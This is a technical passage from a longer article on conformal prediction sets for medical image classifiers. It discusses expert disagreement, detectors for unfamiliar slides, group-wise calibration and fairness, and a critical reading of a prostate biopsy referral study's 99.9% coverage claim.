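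The mix of classes also changed, with high-grade tiles making up 3.6% of the calibration set and 8.9% of the test set. If the prediction sets contained the right label for only half of the high-grade tiles in both datasets, this change would lower coverage from 95% to about 92.5%, a drop that explains less than half of the gap.

Slides shared between the training and calibration sets could account for more. The researchers write that no slide appears in more than one set. Yet every class is split almost exactly 70 to 30 between training and calibration (123 and 52 tiles for the high-grade class, for example). Randomly splitting individual tiles within each class would produce this pattern, but it is hard to achieve while keeping whole slides together. Shared slides would have made the threshold too low.

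APS and RAPS may have had the same problem without showing it. Hagos and colleagues used versions of these rules that include the label at which the running total crosses the threshold, so the sets usually held one more label than the coverage proof requires. At an α of 0.20, APS had coverage of 86% to 89%, against a target of 80%. A developer who looked only at APS would have seen no sign that the calibration had gone wrong.

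### What coverage means when experts disagree

These coverage figures are calculated as if the majority label were the truth. If seven of ten dermatologists call a lesion a nevus and three call it a melanoma, the set {nevus} counts as a complete success, although three of the experts would consider it a miss.

Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, propose measuring coverage against the whole spread of expert opinion. If $\lambda_y(X)$ is the share of opinion in favour of label $y$, their *aggregated coverage* is

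$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{y \in C(X)} \lambda_y(X)\Big]$$

For the lesion above, {nevus} scores 0.70 and {nevus, melanoma} scores 1.

They applied this to 1,949 skin cases with 419 possible conditions. The dermatologists had given ranked lists instead of single labels, so the researchers converted the ranks into shares. A condition gets one point for being ranked first, half a point for second, and so on, with tied conditions dividing the points. If one dermatologist ranks nevus first and melanoma second, and another lists only melanoma, then nevus has 1 point and melanoma has 1.5, so their shares are 40% and 60%.

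To calibrate on these shares, Stutz and colleagues draw several labels at random for each calibration case, in proportion to expert opinion. They score every drawn label and compute one threshold from all the scores. In the example with ten dermatologists, the classifier might give nevus 0.90 and melanoma 0.06. Calibrating on the majority label gives one LAC score of 0.10. Ten random draws would typically produce seven scores of 0.10 and three of 0.94. High scores like these three raise the threshold, so the sets for new patients grow.

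With one label drawn per case, this is ordinary split conformal prediction and the usual guarantee holds, but the result depends heavily on which labels are drawn. The researchers therefore drew ten labels per case. Ten copies of one case are not exchangeable with a single new case, so the proven coverage falls from $1-\alpha$ to $1-2\alpha$. They aimed for 73% coverage, to match the accuracy of the classifier's top three answers, so the guarantee was only 46%, though measured coverage stayed close to 73%. A second version of the method sets aside some calibration cases for a correction and restores almost the full guarantee. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) proposes using e-values instead, which are measures of evidence that statisticians can average over dependent labels without this loss.

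Sets calibrated on majority labels covered only 62% of expert opinion in the skin cases. Calibrating on each label's share of expert opinion raised coverage to the intended 73%, and the average set grew from 2.66 labels to 4.57. Stutz and colleagues show a case in which the smaller set left out melanoma even though experts had listed it.

The method corrects the threshold but doesn't change the classifier's probabilities for an image. Both kinds of calibration apply one threshold to those probabilities, so developers could get the same sets by calibrating on majority labels with a smaller α, though they need the expert opinions to find out how much smaller. The sets may still be large for clear images and small for ambiguous ones.

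Expert opinion can also be wrong. Stutz and colleagues argue that covering expert opinion is the best anyone can offer when nobody observes the true diagnosis. But if a biopsy could settle the diagnosis, much of the disagreement is error, and widening the sets to include mistaken opinions doesn't help. Penso and Goldberger (2024), in *A Conformal Prediction Score that is Robust to Label Noise*, assume instead that each image has one true label and that the calibration labels are noisy copies of it. They use the noise level to estimate what the scores would have been with clean labels. Developers therefore have to decide why their experts disagree before they choose a method.

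### Checking for unfamiliar images first

Hagos and colleagues also tested the networks on unfamiliar input by adding increasing amounts of random noise to the cervical tiles. The sets widened for ResNet-50 but not for the other two networks, whereas only EfficientNet-B0's sets had widened for bone marrow cells. A team that tested ResNet-50 only on noisy images would therefore have wrongly concluded that its sets also widen for bone marrow cells. The researchers attribute the difference to the features each network extracts, which the conformal step cannot change.

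*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* uses conformal prediction to flag unreliable predictions on prostate tissue, but the cervical results suggest that this will not work for every network. A safer design first runs a separate detector that scores how unlike the training data each image is. Images that score above a chosen limit go to a person without a prediction set. Developers should fix the limit in advance and apply the same detector and limit to the calibration cases. Otherwise the accepted new cases would differ from the calibration cases, and exchangeability would fail.

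TRUECAM, built by Zhang and colleagues, works this way. It distinguishes between two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, on slides of lung tissue. The researchers trained it on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large American collection, and also tested it on 416 patients from a second collection. For unfamiliar input, they used slides from 631 patients with cancers of other organs, mostly the bladder. High-grade bladder cancer can look very much like lung cancer under the microscope.

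A patient with bladder cancer has neither of the two diagnoses that the prediction sets can include, so no set can contain the right one. When lung patients were mixed with an equal number of patients who had neither diagnosis, and no detector was used, coverage fell to 47.8% against a target of 95%. This is almost exactly half the target, as one would expect if the sets worked for the lung patients and failed for everyone else.

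### What each part of TRUECAM contributed

*Distance-aware features.* TRUECAM limits how much each layer of the network can stretch its input, which is meant to keep distances between features in proportion to distances between images. For two images $x_1$ and $x_2$ with features $h(x_1)$ and $h(x_2)$, the aim is

$$L_1\,\lVert x_1 - x_2\rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert \;\le\; L_2\,\lVert x_1 - x_2\rVert$$

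where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are positive constants. The lower bound guards against feature collapse. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then replaces the network's last layer, and its uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. With an older network, Inception-v3, these changes raised accuracy from 84.3% to 87.5% of patients in the first collection.

A lung slide can yield tens of thousands of tiles, many of which show no tumour. Zhang and colleagues grouped the training tiles by their features and found three groups, one for each of the two cancer types and one in which neither type had a clear majority. They discarded this ambiguous group, which held two thirds of the tiles, and retrained the network. Accuracy rose by a further 2.8% in the first collection and 8.1% in the second. Discarding the same number of tiles at random lowered accuracy, so the gain depended on which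 tiles they removed.

With two labels, a prediction set containing both amounts to declining to answer. At an α of 0.05, the complete system declined to answer for about 15 of the 89 test patients, and wrong diagnoses fell from 14 with the original network to fewer than 4. At an α of 0.01, before ambiguous tiles were removed, only 1.9% of single answers were wrong, compared with about one in eight without the sets. But only about 32 of the 89 patients got a correct single answer at that setting, judging from the published comparisons. The researchers had calibrated on 100 patients, and with 100 cases the threshold for 99% coverage is the worst score among them.

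*The detector.* For Inception-v3, the best detector turned out to be a simple one:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_k p_k(x_i)$$

The score for a slide is one minus the top probability, averaged over the slide's $N$ tiles. Its AUROC for separating other cancers from lung cancer was 0.876 with the original network, 0.898 with distance-aware features and 0.949 after the ambiguous tiles were removed. Removing these tiles improved detection more than the distance-aware features did.

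A detector based on probabilities can fail in the same way as set size, because it will pass an unfamiliar slide whose tiles all get confident labels. The Gaussian process provides a different signal, distance from the training data. Distance worked less well than the probabilities for Inception-v3 but better for UNI and CONCH, two networks pretrained on large, varied collections of tissue images. For these two networks, its AUROCs were 0.967 and 0.984, against 0.882 and 0.750 for the probabilities. Zhang and colleagues suggest that distance becomes informative only when a network's features describe the tissue well.

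With Inception-v3, a detector set to catch 99% of the other cancers also rejected 39% of the lung cases. The researchers therefore let some unfamiliar slides through and compensated by enlarging the prediction sets with conformal risk control. Coverage then stayed near 95% over a wide range of mixtures of lung and other cancers, but fell when they removed either the detector or the risk control. Larger sets still can't include a diagnosis that isn't among the classifier's labels. If a share $r$ of the accepted patients have some other cancer and count as misses, coverage among the lung patients has to rise to $0.95/(1-r)$ to keep overall coverage at 95%. For an $r$ of 3%, that is 97.9%. Above 5%, the required coverage exceeds 100%, so no set size is enough.

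False alarms could be a bigger problem in a hospital than in these tests. At a limit where 95% of its alarms were correct, the Inception-v3 detector found 93% of the patients with other cancers. The test mixture had 631 such patients and only 189 with lung cancer. These figures imply that the detector also rejected about 31 of the lung patients, or 16%. If only 10 of a hospital's 1,000 lung slides came from another organ, the detector would catch about 9 of them at the same limit and reject about 160 genuine lung slides.

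Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the detector could miss new kinds of unfamiliar slide because its limit was chosen using known ones. The detector also improved accuracy on the second collection by screening out slides that differed from the first, but they could not identify what had changed. A hospital monitoring a new scanner would need to know that. They have not tested TRUECAM with more than two diagnoses, or with pathologists taking over the cases it leaves unclassified.

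## Checking individual diseases and patient groups

Marginal coverage can hide poor coverage of a patient group just as easily as poor coverage of a rare disease. Suppose 50 of a clinic's 1,000 patients are in a minority, such as people with darker skin than the others or people with the same rare cancer.

| Patients | Number | Set contains the diagnosis | Set misses it | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
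| Majority | 950 | 874 | 76 | 92% |
| Minority | 50 | 26 | 24 | 52% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |

A minority patient is six times as likely as a majority patient to get a prediction set that omits the true diagnosis, even though overall coverage is exactly on target. Mehrtens and colleagues give a similar example with white and black dermatology patients. In their own tests, coverage of melanoma was below target.

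Developers can find such gaps by computing coverage and set size separately for each disease and group. They should report the number of test cases beside each figure, because estimates from small groups are imprecise. For the minority in the table, the 95% confidence interval for coverage runs from about 37% to 66%, which is clearly too low. But if a group has only 10 test cases and the sets contain the diagnosis in all 10, its true coverage could still be as low as 74%. A team that tests 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm.

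### A separate threshold for each disease or group

The standard remedy is *Mondrian conformal prediction*, which Vovk and others described in 2003. Its name comes from the painter Piet Mondrian, who divided his canvases into rectangles. It has three steps:

1. Divide the calibration cases into parts that don't overlap, such as diseases or skin types.
2. In each part $k$, sort the $n_k$ scores and take the one at rank $\lceil (n_k+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as that part's threshold, $\hat{q}_k$.
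3. For a new image, use the threshold that belongs to the patient's group. If the parts are diseases, nobody knows yet which one the patient has, so compare each possible label with the threshold for that disease.

With $g(x)$ for the patient's group, the two kinds of set are

$$C_{\text{group}}(x) = \{y : s(x,y) \le \hat{q}_{g(x)}\}, \qquad C_{\text{disease}}(x) = \{y : s(x,y) \le \hat{q}_{y}\}$$

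The earlier proof of coverage applies within each part. If a new melanoma is exchangeable with the calibration melanomas, its score is equally likely to have any rank among theirs.

Suppose the clinic calibrates LAC by disease and gets thresholds of 0.40 for nevus, 0.98 for melanoma and 0.85 for keratosis. Melanoma has the highest threshold because the classifier often gives real melanomas a low probability. To enter the set, nevus now needs a probability of at least 0.60, melanoma 0.02 and keratosis 0.15. Image C, the melanoma that the classifier misclassifies as a nevus, gets {nevus, melanoma} as long as its melanoma probability is at least 0.02, so the set now includes the true diagnosis. But image A, the ordinary mole, gets the same two labels because its melanoma probability is 0.04. Image B, with probabilities of 0.48, 0.31 and 0.21, gets {melanoma, keratosis}, which leaves out the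 classifier's first choice. A doctor who didn't know about the separate thresholds would probably think this was an error.

Each group needs enough calibration cases of its own to meet the minimum sample size. Seven diseases, two sexes, three age bands and six skin types make 252 combinations. At 100 cases each, the clinic would need 25,200 labelled images, and far more in practice because some combinations are rare. Mehrtens and colleagues doubt that hospitals could collect enough cases for rare conditions, or for MRI scans and tissue slides.

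Separate thresholds also shift misses from one group to the other. If both groups in the table had 90% coverage, the sets would miss 5 minority patients instead of 24 and 95 majority patients instead of 76, so the total would still be 100. A clinic that doesn't want to lower the majority's coverage can keep that group's threshold and raise only the minority's. Overall coverage then rises to 91.9%, and only minority patients get longer lists.

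### Why no method can promise 90% for every patient

The method fails when patients are divided so finely that each group contains only one. Suppose a procedure guaranteed 90% coverage for each individual image, whatever population the patients came from, and was given a photograph of a lesion that looks unlike any in the calibration set. Two populations could differ only in such lesions, which are nevi in one and melanomas in the other. If these lesions are rare enough, calibration sets from the two populations will almost never contain one, so the procedure can't distinguish the populations and will treat the photograph the same way in both.

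To meet its guarantee in both populations, the procedure must include nevus and melanoma at least 90% of the time each. The same reasoning applies to every other label and to nearly every photograph, including easy ones. With three labels, the sets would average at least 2.7 labels, as they would if the classifier's scores were random noise. Vovk proved a result of this kind in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved another.

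The promise can hold under extra assumptions. In *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) mention two such assumptions, that the chance of each diagnosis changes smoothly between similar images, or that only a limited number of different inputs exist. They think such assumptions are often violated. Kaur and colleagues add that the promise is hard to interpret when the image fully determines the diagnosis, because a finished set then either contains the right label or doesn't. Coverage for groups is a compromise that requires someone to choose the groups.

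### Group-wise sets for skin photographs

Romano, Candès and two others proposed in 2020 that every protected group should get the same coverage, a standard they called *equalized coverage*. Lu and colleagues applied it to medical images a year later. They interviewed four clinicians from one large hospital system who had between 5 and 20 years of experience with medical imaging. A radiologist told them not to "overwhelm the radiologist with 83% or 87%" and preferred a few plain categories, such as "highly confident" or "uncertain". A neuroradiologist and a neurologist suggested that in some settings the software should not show low-confidence predictions at all, which would hide the cases that a long list is meant to flag. The least experienced of the four, a clinical fellow, raised fairness and wanted dashboards that break results down by age and race. The fellow also wanted thresholds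 adjusted regularly as diseases become more or less common.

Lu and colleagues then calibrated sets separately for each skin type on the 16,577 photographs in Fitzpatrick 17k. The Fitzpatrick scale runs from type 1 (lightest skin) to type 6 (darkest). The table gives their measures of how much coverage and average set size differed between skin types.

| Method | Coverage gap, α = 0.10 | Size gap, α = 0.10 | Coverage gap, α = 0.50 | Size gap, α = 0.50 |
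|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS | 2.6 points | 3.5 labels | 5.9 points | 1.4 labels |
| APS by skin type | 2.4 points | 9.7 labels | 4.5 points | 2.8 labels |
| RAPS | 2.6 points | 3.6 labels | 5.7 points | 1.3 labels |
| RAPS by skin type | 2.2 points | 9.1 labels | 3.9 points | 2.7 labels |

(Their printed formula divides by the number of skin types instead of the number of pairs. If they calculated the gaps that way, the average difference between two of the six types is 2.5 times smaller than shown, but the comparison between methods is unaffected.)

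At an α of 0.10, separate thresholds barely narrowed the coverage gap and nearly tripled the size gap. Coverage already differed little between skin types, and near 90% coverage, a small gain probably requires adding many more of the collection's 114 labels to the sets. Skin types 1 and 6 got the largest sets. Lu and colleagues suggest that type 1's sets are large because malignant conditions are more common in the photographs of light skin (15.4% for type 1, against 9.6% for type 6), and type 6's because it makes up only about 4% of the collection.

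Lu and colleagues also found that set size correlated slightly less with the classifier's uncertainty after group-wise calibration. For APS, the rank correlation between set size and entropy, a measure of how evenly the classifier spreads its probability, fell from 0.81 to 0.77. They take this as a sign that the sets adapt to real differences between groups. But group-wise calibration could also make set size harder to use as a warning. Two patients whose images get identical probabilities can get sets of different sizes because of their skin type, so a clinic that sorts patients by set size would be comparing measurements on different scales.

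### A foundation model across age, sex and ethnicity

*Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* examined a newer kind of model, the foundation model, which is a large network trained on broad data that developers adapt to many tasks. The researchers used one that Google had trained on skin images, left it unchanged, and trained a small classifier on its features. Their data were 23,254 images with eight diagnoses from ISIC 2019, whose patients are mostly white, and 12,209 images with twelve diagnoses from the ASAN collection, whose patients are Asian. The classifier was right for 70.3% of the ISIC test images and 68.8% of the ASAN ones. The researchers set the target coverage of the prediction sets at 80%.

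The researchers report that coverage missed its target by at most 0.19 percentage points for ISIC and 0.04 for ASAN. Those errors are too small to be believable for new patients, because with 1,274 ASAN test images, chance alone would typically move coverage by about a percentage point. The figures would make sense if the researchers had measured coverage on the calibration cases, where it matches the target by construction.

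They give no coverage figures for separate sexes, ages or ethnic groups. Their charts show that most ISIC sets contained one or two labels, including those for lesions on the front and back of the torso. Instead of coverage by group, they report how often the true diagnosis was among the two most probable labels in the set. This was between 80% and 100% for the ISIC diagnoses, for both sexes and in all three age bands (under 30, 30 to 60 and over 60). Coverage must be at least as high as this measure, so the result is somewhat reassuring. But the rarest diagnosis, dermatofibroma, had only about 48 test images, an average of eight for each combination of age band and sex.

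For the ASAN diagnoses, the measure was roughly 70% to 90%, and most sets had several labels. This doesn't establish that the tool works less well for Asian patients, because the ASAN classifier chose among twelve diagnoses instead of eight, and the two collections differ in how doctors took the pictures. A fair comparison of ethnic groups would need patients from the same clinics, with the same cameras and the same list of diagnoses.

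### When groups are many and small

Checking one attribute at a time can miss an affected group. Xu and colleagues give an example in which white women and black men are hard to classify, while black women and white men are easy. Half of each sex and half of each race is then hard to classify, so checking by sex alone or by race alone reveals no problem. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes, so developers can't simply test them all.

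Xu and colleagues train a network to search the calibration data for the group with the lowest coverage, excluding groups below a minimum size. For each patient, they then build one set with the ordinary threshold and others with thresholds from the groups found. The final set includes every label that appears in any of these sets, so it is never smaller than the ordinary one. The minimum size matters because their error bound grows as the group shrinks, making the search least reliable for the smallest groups.

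Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, avoid group labels altogether, which helps when a hospital doesn't record race or may not use it. Their method learns a few typical patterns of scores, $F_1$ to $F_K$, and estimates from each patient's features how much weight each pattern deserves:

$$\hat{F}(s \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\,F_k(s)$$

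This converts a raw score into an estimated percentile for patients of that kind. A score of 0.80 might be ordinary for patients who are hard to classify and extreme for those who are easy. One percentile threshold then applies to all patients, so no group needs its own calibration set. The usual overall guarantee still holds, but equal coverage across groups is guaranteed only if the estimated percentiles are exactly right. Zhong and colleagues report smaller coverage gaps than existing methods, with prediction sets of similar or smaller size.

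Coverage can also be equal across broad groups but differ widely within them. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this using biographies, census records and time-use surveys, none of them medical. When they calibrated separately for men and women on the biographies, coverage still differed between the sexes by 16.1 percentage points within one occupation.

Their remedy, Tilted Mondrian, changes the scores before calibration. It uses a separate batch of labelled cases to find the subgroups with too much coverage and raises their scores a little, which makes labels harder to admit. It lowers the scores of subgroups with too little coverage. The developers then calibrate one threshold for each broad group as usual, so the guarantee for those groups still holds. For the biographies, the worst gap fell to 9.0 points and the average set grew by only 0.012 labels. The worst gap also shrank on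 both census tasks, but it rose from 1.0 to 1.3 points on the time-use survey.

The gains have a limit, because a group's coverage is the weighted average of coverage in its subgroups:

$$\sum_z \pi_g(z)\,\big(c^{\text{new}}_{g,z} - c^{\text{old}}_{g,z}\big) = 0$$

Here $\pi_g(z)$ is the share of group $g$ in subgroup $z$, and $c$ is coverage. Any gain in one subgroup's coverage must be offset by losses in the others. When the neglected subgroup is small, a small loss for the others allows it a large gain. If it makes up 5% of the group and everyone else loses one percentage point of coverage, it can gain as much as 19 points. The harder problem is that nobody can measure coverage accurately in a subgroup with only a handful of cases.

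When a classifier covers many rare diseases, developers can use *label-clustered* calibration, which groups diseases with similar scores into clusters and computes a threshold for each cluster. This requires fewer cases than computing a threshold for each disease, but the coverage guarantee applies only to the cluster's average. Coverage for melanoma could therefore still be below the target if coverage for other diseases in its cluster were above it.

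Gao and colleagues also warn that comparing average set sizes between groups can mislead. Suppose older patients average 1.3 labels at a screening clinic and 3.6 at a referral clinic, while younger patients average 1.5 and 4.0. Older patients get smaller sets at both clinics. But if 80% of older patients and 20% of younger patients attend the referral clinic, the overall averages are 3.1 labels for older patients and 2.0 for younger patients. Developers should therefore compare groups within each clinic, or reweight them to the same mix of cases, before concluding that a tool burdens one group.

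### Equal coverage or equal set size

Equal coverage across groups tends to produce longer prediction sets for the group that is harder to classify. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested whether those sets help people equally. They recruited 600 paid volunteers online for three tasks: guessing a person's occupation from a photograph shown for one second, guessing an occupation from a short biography, and naming the emotion in a voice recording. Each volunteer answered 50 questions. A quarter had no help, and the rest saw one of three kinds of prediction set, all designed for 90% coverage.

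The researchers measured how much the sets raised the odds of a correct answer for each group of people shown in the task, then divided the largest improvement by the smallest. A ratio of 1 means all groups benefited equally. In each cell below, the first figure is for a single threshold and the second is for a separate threshold per group.

| Task | Coverage gap (points) | Set size gap (labels) | Ratio of benefits |
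|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, four age groups | 11.4, then 2.6 | 0.75, then 3.16 | 1.26, then 1.51 |
| Biographies, by sex | 2.7, then 0.0 | 0.03, then 0.43 | 1.12, then 1.33 |
| Voice recordings, by sex | 3.9, then 0.6 | 0.07, then 0.71 | 1.01, then 1.28 |

Equalizing coverage across groups made the benefits of prediction sets more uneven in all three tasks. With separate thresholds for each group, the sets raised the odds of a correct answer by 37% for photographs of younger people and lowered them by 9% for photographs of older people, although the decrease was not statistically significant. Cresswell and colleagues explain that people do best when the sets are small, so the group that was already easy to classify gains most. They recommend equalizing set sizes, or the share of one-label sets, instead.

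In one of their own tests, making the sets nearly equal in size was not enough to make the benefits equal. The third kind of set used a single threshold chosen to give a fixed average number of labels. On the biographies, its average size differed between men and women by only 0.01 labels, but the ratio of benefits was 1.34, about as unequal as with separate thresholds. The volunteers were also not doctors, and a doctor with time to examine a lesion may use a long list better than someone who saw a photograph for one second.

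In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with more calibration methods and a fourth task, predicting income. They replaced the volunteers with language models, which reproduced the order of the human results but not their size. For the voice recordings with separate thresholds, one sex benefited 79% more than the other, compared with 28% in the human experiment. In all four tasks, benefits were less equal under methods with smaller coverage gaps and more equal under methods with smaller size gaps. Separate thresholds by race also raised the average set size in the income task from 5.35 labels to 7.16. Liu and colleagues advise against calibrating by demographic group and prefer calibrating by label cluster.

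The argument for equal coverage is strongest when doctors use prediction sets to rule a disease out. In the clinic described at the start, 24 of the 50 minority patients get a set that omits their diagnosis. Making set sizes equal across groups would not help these patients, and developers could do it by cutting labels from the minority's sets, which would add to the misses. Lu and colleagues argue that diseases differ in frequency between groups, so a fair tool may have to give them different sets. A larger set can accurately reflect the classifier's greater uncertainty about these patients. Coverage also has a guarantee that is proven for small samples, which set size lacks.

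The argument for making prediction sets equal in size across patient groups is strongest when someone must choose one answer quickly and a missed diagnosis is easy to correct. A patient gains little from a guarantee that the right diagnosis is among nine if the doctor can't consider them all. Equal coverage can then look fair in an audit even though most of the benefit goes to the patients who were already best served.

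For a dangerous disease, missing the diagnosis does more harm than including an extra label, so developers should first set a minimum coverage for that disease, then compare set sizes and doctors' accuracy between patient groups. The experiments aren't evidence against this, because they used separate thresholds for age, sex and race rather than for diagnoses, and the same melanoma threshold would apply to every patient.

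The two goals conflict only while the classifier stays the same. If it improves on hard cases, those patients can have both higher coverage and shorter lists. In the foundation model study, the researchers trained the classifier more often on the diagnoses it was getting wrong. In the ISIC images, the share of squamous cell carcinomas it recognised rose from 44% to 71% and the share of melanomas rose from 62% to 64%, but the share of actinic keratoses, which are precancerous growths, fell from 58% to 51%.

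## Deciding what a large set should trigger

Even when prediction sets have good coverage for every disease, a clinic still has to decide what staff should do when a set contains several diagnoses. It has four main options:

- Accept the classifier's answer when the set has one label, and refer all other images to a doctor.
- Show the set to the doctor as a short list of diagnoses to consider.
- Order another test that can separate the listed diagnoses.
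- Choose the action that does the least harm if the worst diagnosis on the list is the true one.

Which labels are in the set matters as much as how many there are. The sets {nevus, keratosis} and {nevus, melanoma} both have two labels, but nevus and keratosis are harmless. A patient with the first set can go home whichever diagnosis is right, while a patient with the second needs a biopsy. A clinic can avoid needless referrals by referring a patient only when the diagnoses in the set call for different actions.

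Sending the first patient home means ruling out melanoma, so it is safe only if coverage for melanoma is high.

### Referring prostate biopsies

*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (2022) is the most detailed demonstration of referral, though Mehrtens and colleagues criticised it for relying on one-label sets. Henrik Olsson and colleagues added prediction sets to a system that looks for cancer in digitised prostate biopsies (thin cores of tissue). Most of the biopsies came from a screening trial of men aged 50 to 69 in Stockholm. They trained the system on 6,951 biopsies from 1,069 men, calibrated it on 837 biopsies from another 123 men, and tested it on 794 biopsies from a further 123.

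The only labels were "benign" and "cancer", and each had its own threshold, with a target coverage of 99.9%. Under the study's design, a biopsy whose set contained both labels would go to a pathologist. Olsson and colleagues also tested the system on 179 biopsies with rare kinds of tissue that pathologists find hard too, either benign tissue that resembles cancer or unusual forms of cancer.

| Biopsies | Number | Errors by the classifier alone | Wrong one-label sets | Referred |
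|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, benign | 440 | 4 | 0 | 125 (28%) |
| Ordinary, cancer | 354 | 10 | 1 | 50 (14%) |
| Ordinary, all | 794 | 14 | 1 | 175 (22%) |
| Rare, benign | 108 | 34 | 2 | 106 (98%) |
| Rare, cancer | 71 | 10 | 1 | 37 (52%) |
| Rare, all | 179 | 44 | 3 | 143 (80%) |

On the ordinary biopsies, the two-label sets caught nearly all the classifier's errors. If the one remaining error was also among the original 14, the classifier was wrong on 13 of the 175 referred biopsies (7.4%) and on 1 of the 619 others (0.16%). Referring the same share of biopsies (22%) at random would have caught about 3 errors. But because there are only two possible labels, a laboratory could get the same referrals by setting two cut-offs on the cancer probability, so the benefit comes more from referral than from conformal prediction.

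The 2% error rate on rare tissue (three errors in 179 biopsies) is less reassuring than it looks, because only 36 of those biopsies got a one-label set. All three errors were among those 36, an error rate of 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 22%. Of the 108 benign biopsies, the system referred 106 and labelled the other two as cancer. Referral was the right response to tissue that barely appeared in its training data, but a pathologist would still have had to diagnose all 106.

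Referring a case to a pathologist doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis. The study by Olsson and colleagues was retrospective, so no pathologist received a referral from the system. They calculated how well the system and a pathologist might do together, and the area under the ROC curve rose from 99.7% to 99.9%. But they assumed that the pathologist would read the referred biopsies with expert accuracy, and that assumption most needs testing.

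If pathologists misread a share $e$ of the referred biopsies, total errors on the ordinary biopsies are $1 + 175e$. This is lower than the classifier's 14 only if $e$ is below 7.4%. Olsson and colleagues cite a 2% error rate for pathologists, which would give 4 or 5 errors in total, but that rate is for biopsies in general, and the referred ones are probably harder.

### The 99.9% claim

Olsson and colleagues had too few calibration cases to guarantee 99.9% coverage. They calibrated on 471 benign biopsies and 366 cancers, but the standard rule needs at least 999 of each.

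They used an equivalent form of conformal prediction that gives each label a p-value and keeps the label if its p-value is above α. The standard formula is

$$p(x,y) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x,y)\}}{n+1}$$

where the calibration scores $s_i$ come from the $n$ cases with label $y$, and the added 1 counts the new case. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/472, or 0.0021, for "benign" and 1/367, or 0.0027, for "cancer". Both are above 0.001, so neither label could ever leave a set. All 794 biopsies would have gone to a pathologist.

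The Methods section instead describes the p-value as the proportion of cases with more extreme scores, without the added 1. That proportion can be zero, which would explain how 619 biopsies got a single label. If the calculation followed this description, the set excluded a label only when its score was worse than every calibration score for that label. A target of 99.99% would then have produced the same sets.

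When the threshold is the worst calibration score, average coverage is guaranteed to be at least $n/(n+1)$, which is 99.79% for benign biopsies and 99.73% for cancers. The guarantee therefore allows a miss rate of up to 0.27% for cancers, nearly three times the stated 0.1%. The standard rule gives the same thresholds at a target of 99.7%, so the researchers could have claimed 99.7% coverage for the same sets.

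Even 99.7% is an average over possible calibration sets. Long-run coverage of cancers follows a Beta distribution, so the chance that it is below 99.9% is $0.999^{366}$, or 69%. The researchers could be 95% confident only that it was at least 99.2%, and less in practice, because each man contributed about seven biopsies, which aren't independent. The test results don't settle whether coverage reaches 99.9%, because one error in 794 is 0.13%, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 0.7%.

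The shortage was avoidable. The training data contained 3,227 cancers and 3,724 benign biopsies, and moving 633 of the cancers and 528 of the benign biopsies into the calibration set would have met the minimum. Olsson and colleagues have published their code with demonstration data as *heolss/Conformal_analyses*, but the way it computes p-values is worth checking before reuse.

### A referral budget

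Suppose a laboratory examines 1,000 biopsies a week, 50 of them with rare tissue, and the study's rates hold there. It would refer about 209 ordinary biopsies and 40 with rare tissue. At six minutes each, these 249 reviews would take a pathologist about 25 hours.

The expected number of errors is

$$E = E_{\text{accepted}} + \sum_g R_g\,e_g$$

where $E_{\text{accepted}}$ is the number of wrong answers that nobody reviews, $R_g$ is the number of referrals of type $g$, and $e_g$ is the pathologists' error rate on them. The classifier alone would make about 29 errors a week. With referral, about 2 wrong one-label sets would get through. If pathologists misread 2% of the ordinary referrals and 10% of the rare ones (the second rate is a guess), they would add about 8 errors, for a total of 10. Most of the remaining errors would then be in biopsies that the system had rightly referred.

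If the pathologists have only 18 hours, they can review 180 of the 249 referred biopsies. The other 69 get the classifier's answer, and if the laboratory picks those 69 at random, the total rises to about 15 errors. The laboratory can't use set size to choose which biopsies to review, because every referred biopsy has a two-label set. It could rank them by the classifier's probabilities instead, or raise α, which would mean fewer two-label sets but more wrong one-label sets. The laboratory should compare these plans on its own labelled cases before it chooses one.

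Referral may also save less work than the study's figures suggest. Of the 794 ordinary biopsies, 78% got a correct single label, but 303 of those labels were "cancer", and doctors need to know a cancer's grade before they plan treatment. If pathologists do the grading, they still have to read those 303 biopsies as well as the 175 referrals. They could skip only the 316 biopsies (40%) with the set {benign}, one of which was the missed cancer.

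### When several grades are plausible

Olsson and colleagues also built prediction sets for the grade of the 354 cancers, on a scale from 1 (least aggressive) to 5. They tried two confidence levels, then a mixture of 85% for grade 1 and 67% for the other grades. They chose 67% because an expert panel had earlier defined consensus as agreement by two thirds of its members. In the table, a non-empty set counts as wrong if it omits the correct grade.

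| Method | Right grade alone | Right grade among several | Empty set | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 237 (67%) | none | none | 117 (33%) |
| Sets, 67% | 174 (49%) | 72 (20%) | 10 (3%) | 98 (28%) |
| Sets, 80% | 132 (37%) | 153 (43%) | 7 (2%) | 62 (18%) |
| Sets, 85% for grade 1 and 67% for others | 168 (47%) | 110 (31%) | 6 (2%) | 70 (20%) |

The level of agreement among experts is a weak reason for choosing an error rate. At 67% confidence, the sets missed the right grade for 108 cancers, counting empty sets as misses, hardly fewer than the classifier's 117 errors. For grade 1, the sets were wrong more often than the classifier, 28% of the time against 15%, because the developers had allowed them to miss a third of cases.

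Raising the confidence for grade 1 to 85% cut its errors to 12%. But only 11 of the 62 grade 2 cancers then got a set containing just the correct grade, down from 20, probably because more of their sets included grade 1. Doctors often monitor grade 1 cancers without operating, so a set of {1, 2} can leave the choice of treatment open in a way that {4, 5} may not.

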